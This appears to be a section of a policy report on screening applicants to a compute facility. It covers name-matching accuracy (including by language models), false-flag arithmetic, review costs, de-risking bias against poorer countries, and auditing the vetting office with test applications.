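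Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested financial firms' sanctions screening systems. According to *FCA Sanctions Screening Findings 2026*, a summary by the screening company AML Analytics, 90 percent of alerts identified the right party when the name matched exactly, and 75 percent did when the spelling differed slightly. Titles and suffixes pushed some genuine matches below the alert threshold. Some systems skipped one-word names, so they would not check the many Indonesians who have only one name. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026) adds that some firms tested their systems so little that they couldn't easily detect disguised names or names with non-Latin characters.

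Language models match company names much more accurately than "fuzzy" matching, which scores how similar two strings of letters are. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) found that the models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and identified 11 percent more true matches. They were more than 10,000 times slower, at about half a second per comparison, but this hardly matters to an office that handles a few dozen applications a day.

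However, Allen and Hatfield tested only organisations and street addresses, from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet. They left out personal names because transliteration is difficult, and note that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on the US sanctions lists. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) covers more of the difficult cases, with 756,000 pairs of records that analysts labelled as the same or different. A rule-based system scored 91.3 percent and the best language models 98 to 99 percent. The rules tended to match too many records, while the models' errors were concentrated in names written in different scripts.

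Part of that weakness may be easy to fix. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) describes research on Indian scripts in which models often missed true matches but still scored them much higher than false ones. Much of the problem was a badly placed threshold, so a facility could set its thresholds separately for each pair of scripts. It could also ask for the applicant's name in the original script and a date of birth, which a bank screening a payment often doesn't have.

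### Why most flags are wrong

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms when few applicants are disguised. Suppose 10,000 apply and 50 of them are disguised. A first screen catches 80 percent of the disguised applicants and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones:

0.80 × 50 = 40 true flags

0.05 × 9,950 ≈ 498 false flags

Only 40 of the 538 flags, or about 7 percent, are correct, so an officer who treated a flag as proof would usually be wrong.

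A second, deeper review then upholds 90 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones. The facility refuses 36 disguised applicants and about 25 honest ones, so about two in five refusals are mistakes. It admits 14 disguised applicants because the first screen missed ten and the second review cleared four.

These rates are invented, and nobody knows how many disguised applicants a facility would attract. The next table changes the assumptions one row at a time.

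| Change | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Disguised applicants admitted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 498 | 7% | 14 | 25 |
| Only 5 applicants are disguised | 4 | 500 | 1% | 1 | 25 |
| 500 applicants are disguised | 400 | 475 | 46% | 140 | 24 |
| The first screen makes 92% fewer false flags | 40 | 40 | 50% | 14 | 2 |
| The first screen catches 95% but wrongly flags 15% | 48 | 1,493 | 3% | 7 | 75 |
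| The second review repeats the first screen's mistakes | 40 | 498 | 7% | 10 | 149 |

The fourth row assumes that Allen and Hatfield's improvement would apply to every false flag. That is too optimistic, because many flags would come from odd finances or missing records rather than names. The row still shows that reducing false alarms can help honest applicants greatly without stopping any more disguised applicants.

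The last row assumes that the second officer tends to repeat the first screen's mistakes because she reads the same documents. She upholds every true flag but also 30 percent of the false ones, and the facility refuses 149 honest applicants instead of 25. To avoid this, she needs evidence that the first screen didn't use, such as a call to the applicant's university or a bank record.

A second review is also less likely to catch the ten disguised applicants whom the first screen missed if its errors depend on the first screen's. If a second officer re-read all the cleared files and her errors were independent, she might find nine of the ten. But those ten got through because their papers were convincing. If she also finds the papers convincing in eight of the ten cases, she will catch only two applicants.

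How much harm the 14 can do depends on their tier. Together they could perform 1.4 × 10²³ operations a year with light accounts, or 1.4 × 10²⁴ with standard accounts. The larger figure is above Scher and colleagues' ceiling for a training run.

### What the checks cost

In a study by Acelas and colleagues, experts took 15.6 minutes to vet each customer, which cost US$14.04. An AI set-up cut this to 2.5 minutes and US$1.18, including a person's review of its report. These figures cover searches of public information, so they would help estimate the cost of a first screen but not of an ownership enquiry. If a deep review takes ten hours, which is a guess, and staff earn the study's wage of US$54 an hour, the example above costs the following.

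| Stage | Files | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen by people | 10,000 | 2,600 | US$140,000 |
| Second review | 538 | 5,380 | US$291,000 |
| Total | | 7,980 | US$431,000 |

That is about five full-time officers, or US$12,000 for each disguised applicant they stop. Using AI for the first screen would save about US$129,000 but would not remove the deep reviews, 93 percent of which concern honest people. DNA companies face the same problem. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many comments on American screening guidance named manual review of false positives as the greatest cost.

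The stricter screen, which catches 95 percent of disguised applicants and wrongly flags 15 percent of honest ones, would add about 1,000 deep reviews and stop about seven more disguised applicants. Each additional applicant stopped would cost roughly US$80,000, which may be worth paying if each could train a dangerous model. The screen would also raise the number of honest applicants refused from 25 to 75.

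Much of the burden would fall on applicants as delay. If a deep review holds up each file for four weeks, the 498 honest applicants in the original example would wait a combined 38 years. Most would get their compute eventually, but a doctoral student with a six-month project can't easily spare a month. A small allotment of compute during the review would help, as long as the flag doesn't concern the applicant's identity.

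### When checking a country costs too much

Banks have often responded to expensive checks by dropping the customers who require them, a practice called de-risking. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which carried money from Somalis abroad to their families. By 2016 most banks in Belize had lost full service from the foreign banks that handled their international payments. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of such correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, and that banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and weak controls on illicit money. Low profits in small markets also contributed to the withdrawals.

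A facility wouldn't need to make a profit, but its officers would have similar reasons to avoid certain countries. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) report in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* that legitimate scientists at reputable universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often order from personal email accounts, so a rule that flags every personal address would flag many of them. Acelas and colleagues' AI screeners missed more email flags for Chinese customers than for others, mostly because they did not flag reputable scientists who used personal addresses. Acelas and colleagues count these as errors, though a sensible officer might have done the same.

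Suppose five of 1,000 applicants from several poor states are disguised, and poor documentation raises the group's false-flag rate from 5 to 20 percent. The first screen correctly flags four applicants and wrongly flags 199, so only 2 percent of its flags are right. The share of disguised applicants is the same as elsewhere, but these states generate about four times as many deep reviews per applicant. A manager with a backlog might conclude that they are risky, or leave their files until last.

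Carter and colleagues recommend requiring screeners to establish the same things in every country while accepting different evidence for them. An early version of their order form required approval from an institution's safety officials, until they learned that some highly reputable laboratories have no such process. The facility should also pay for deep reviews from its common budget, publish waiting times and false-flag rates by country, and forbid officers to stop accepting applications from a country because reviewing them takes too long.

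### The case against customer checks, and the reply

Critics of bank-style checks say the checks cost a great deal and stop very little crime. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, put the world's annual spending on financial-crime compliance at US$206 billion in 2023. Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. Nobody can observe the total amount of criminal money, so Pol's 0.1 percent and any higher estimate are both rough.

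Some officials agree with much of the criticism. Findley, Gullo and colleagues quote David Lewis, then executive secretary of FATF, who said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate". He and FATF's president complained of a "tick-box" approach, in which staff complete forms without thinking about risk. Better rules don't help if nobody verifies the answers. Britain's public company register listed an owner called Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven", and for years it did not require proof of identity.

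Defenders of these checks reply that recovered money is the wrong measure, because checks also deter people from applying. This is plausible but hard to prove. The best evidence that rules change behaviour comes from offshore centres. After rich countries pressed them to tighten their laws, agents there proved much harder to fool than agents in those rich countries. Findley and colleagues found that countries with stricter laws tended to comply better in 2010, although strictness accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation.

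The argument about records is stronger. In the Florida chip case, prosecutors could cite wire transfers from China because banks had recorded them. A facility's records would also help it recognise someone who tries again. In the example, a disguised applicant has a 28 percent chance of admission. If the applicant returns twice under new names and nobody connects the attempts, the chance of getting in at least once rises to 63 percent (1 − 0.72³). Keeping the refused applicant's face image, bank details and list of associates could prevent much of that increase.

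The criticism about cost is weak here because half a million dollars a year is small compared with the price of a data centre, and the facility would have thousands of customers to check, whereas banks have billions of payments. The criticism about effectiveness does apply, since banks have spent decades on checks without knowing how many disguised customers they miss. A new facility wouldn't know either unless it tested its checks from the beginning.

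### Auditing the vetting office

Two existing programmes offer models. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the American research consortium EBRC, describes a plan to send invented customers and orders to DNA companies through their normal order systems. According to UK Finance, a trade body for banks, the FCA instead has firms run an artificial set of names through their screening software. The FCA's method is cheap enough to repeat whenever a list or threshold changes, but it tests only the software, while invented customers also test the staff.

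The facility's auditors should report to its governing board, not to the head of vetting. They could submit 50 fake applications a year, spread across the tiers, using documents that member states issue for the purpose. Officers would know that tests take place but not which applications are tests. The auditors would follow each application to a final decision, because a promising first reply doesn't guarantee access, and would withdraw any that are approved before anyone uses the compute. They should avoid using a famous laboratory's name unless they want to test how much officers trust it.

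If the office catches 40 of the 50, its estimated catch rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 percent. With 200 tests, the range narrows to 74 to 85 percent. Combining two or three years of results would therefore give a more precise estimate than one year alone, provided the tests stay equally difficult. The auditors should also send in honest-looking applications in pairs that differ in a single detail, such as the applicant's country. If officers approve the Canadian version in a week and take two months over the Kenyan one, the auditors have found a bias that average waiting times could hide. Pairs that differ only in risk would show whether officers respond to warning signs, which the agents and banks mostly failed to do.

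Test applications show only whether vetting catches the tricks that auditors think of, so the facility also needs deep reviews of real accounts chosen at random. Such reviews measure rare failures poorly. If 14 of 9,939 admitted applicants are disguised, a random sample of 300 has about a 35 percent chance of including at least one. If reviewers find none, as many as 1 percent of admitted applicants, or about 100, could still be disguised. The auditors should sample large accounts more heavily, because mistakes there do more damage, and add any new trick they find to the next year's tests.

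Refusals are much easier to audit because there are only 61. An outside panel could re-examine all of them in about 610 hours, using evidence the first two officers didn't have, and offer compute to any honest applicants it finds.

The auditors should record the cause of every mistake. When Acelas and colleagues examined 126 wrong decisions by people and AI models, they found that 40 percent were made by departing from the criteria, as when a screener decided that a biology department was "not in life sciences" because its university was on a sanctions list. Another 26 percent were made because the screener failed to find information, such as a researcher's move to a new employer. Clearer instructions could prevent many of the departures from the criteria. Finding the missing information would take better sources or more time per file.
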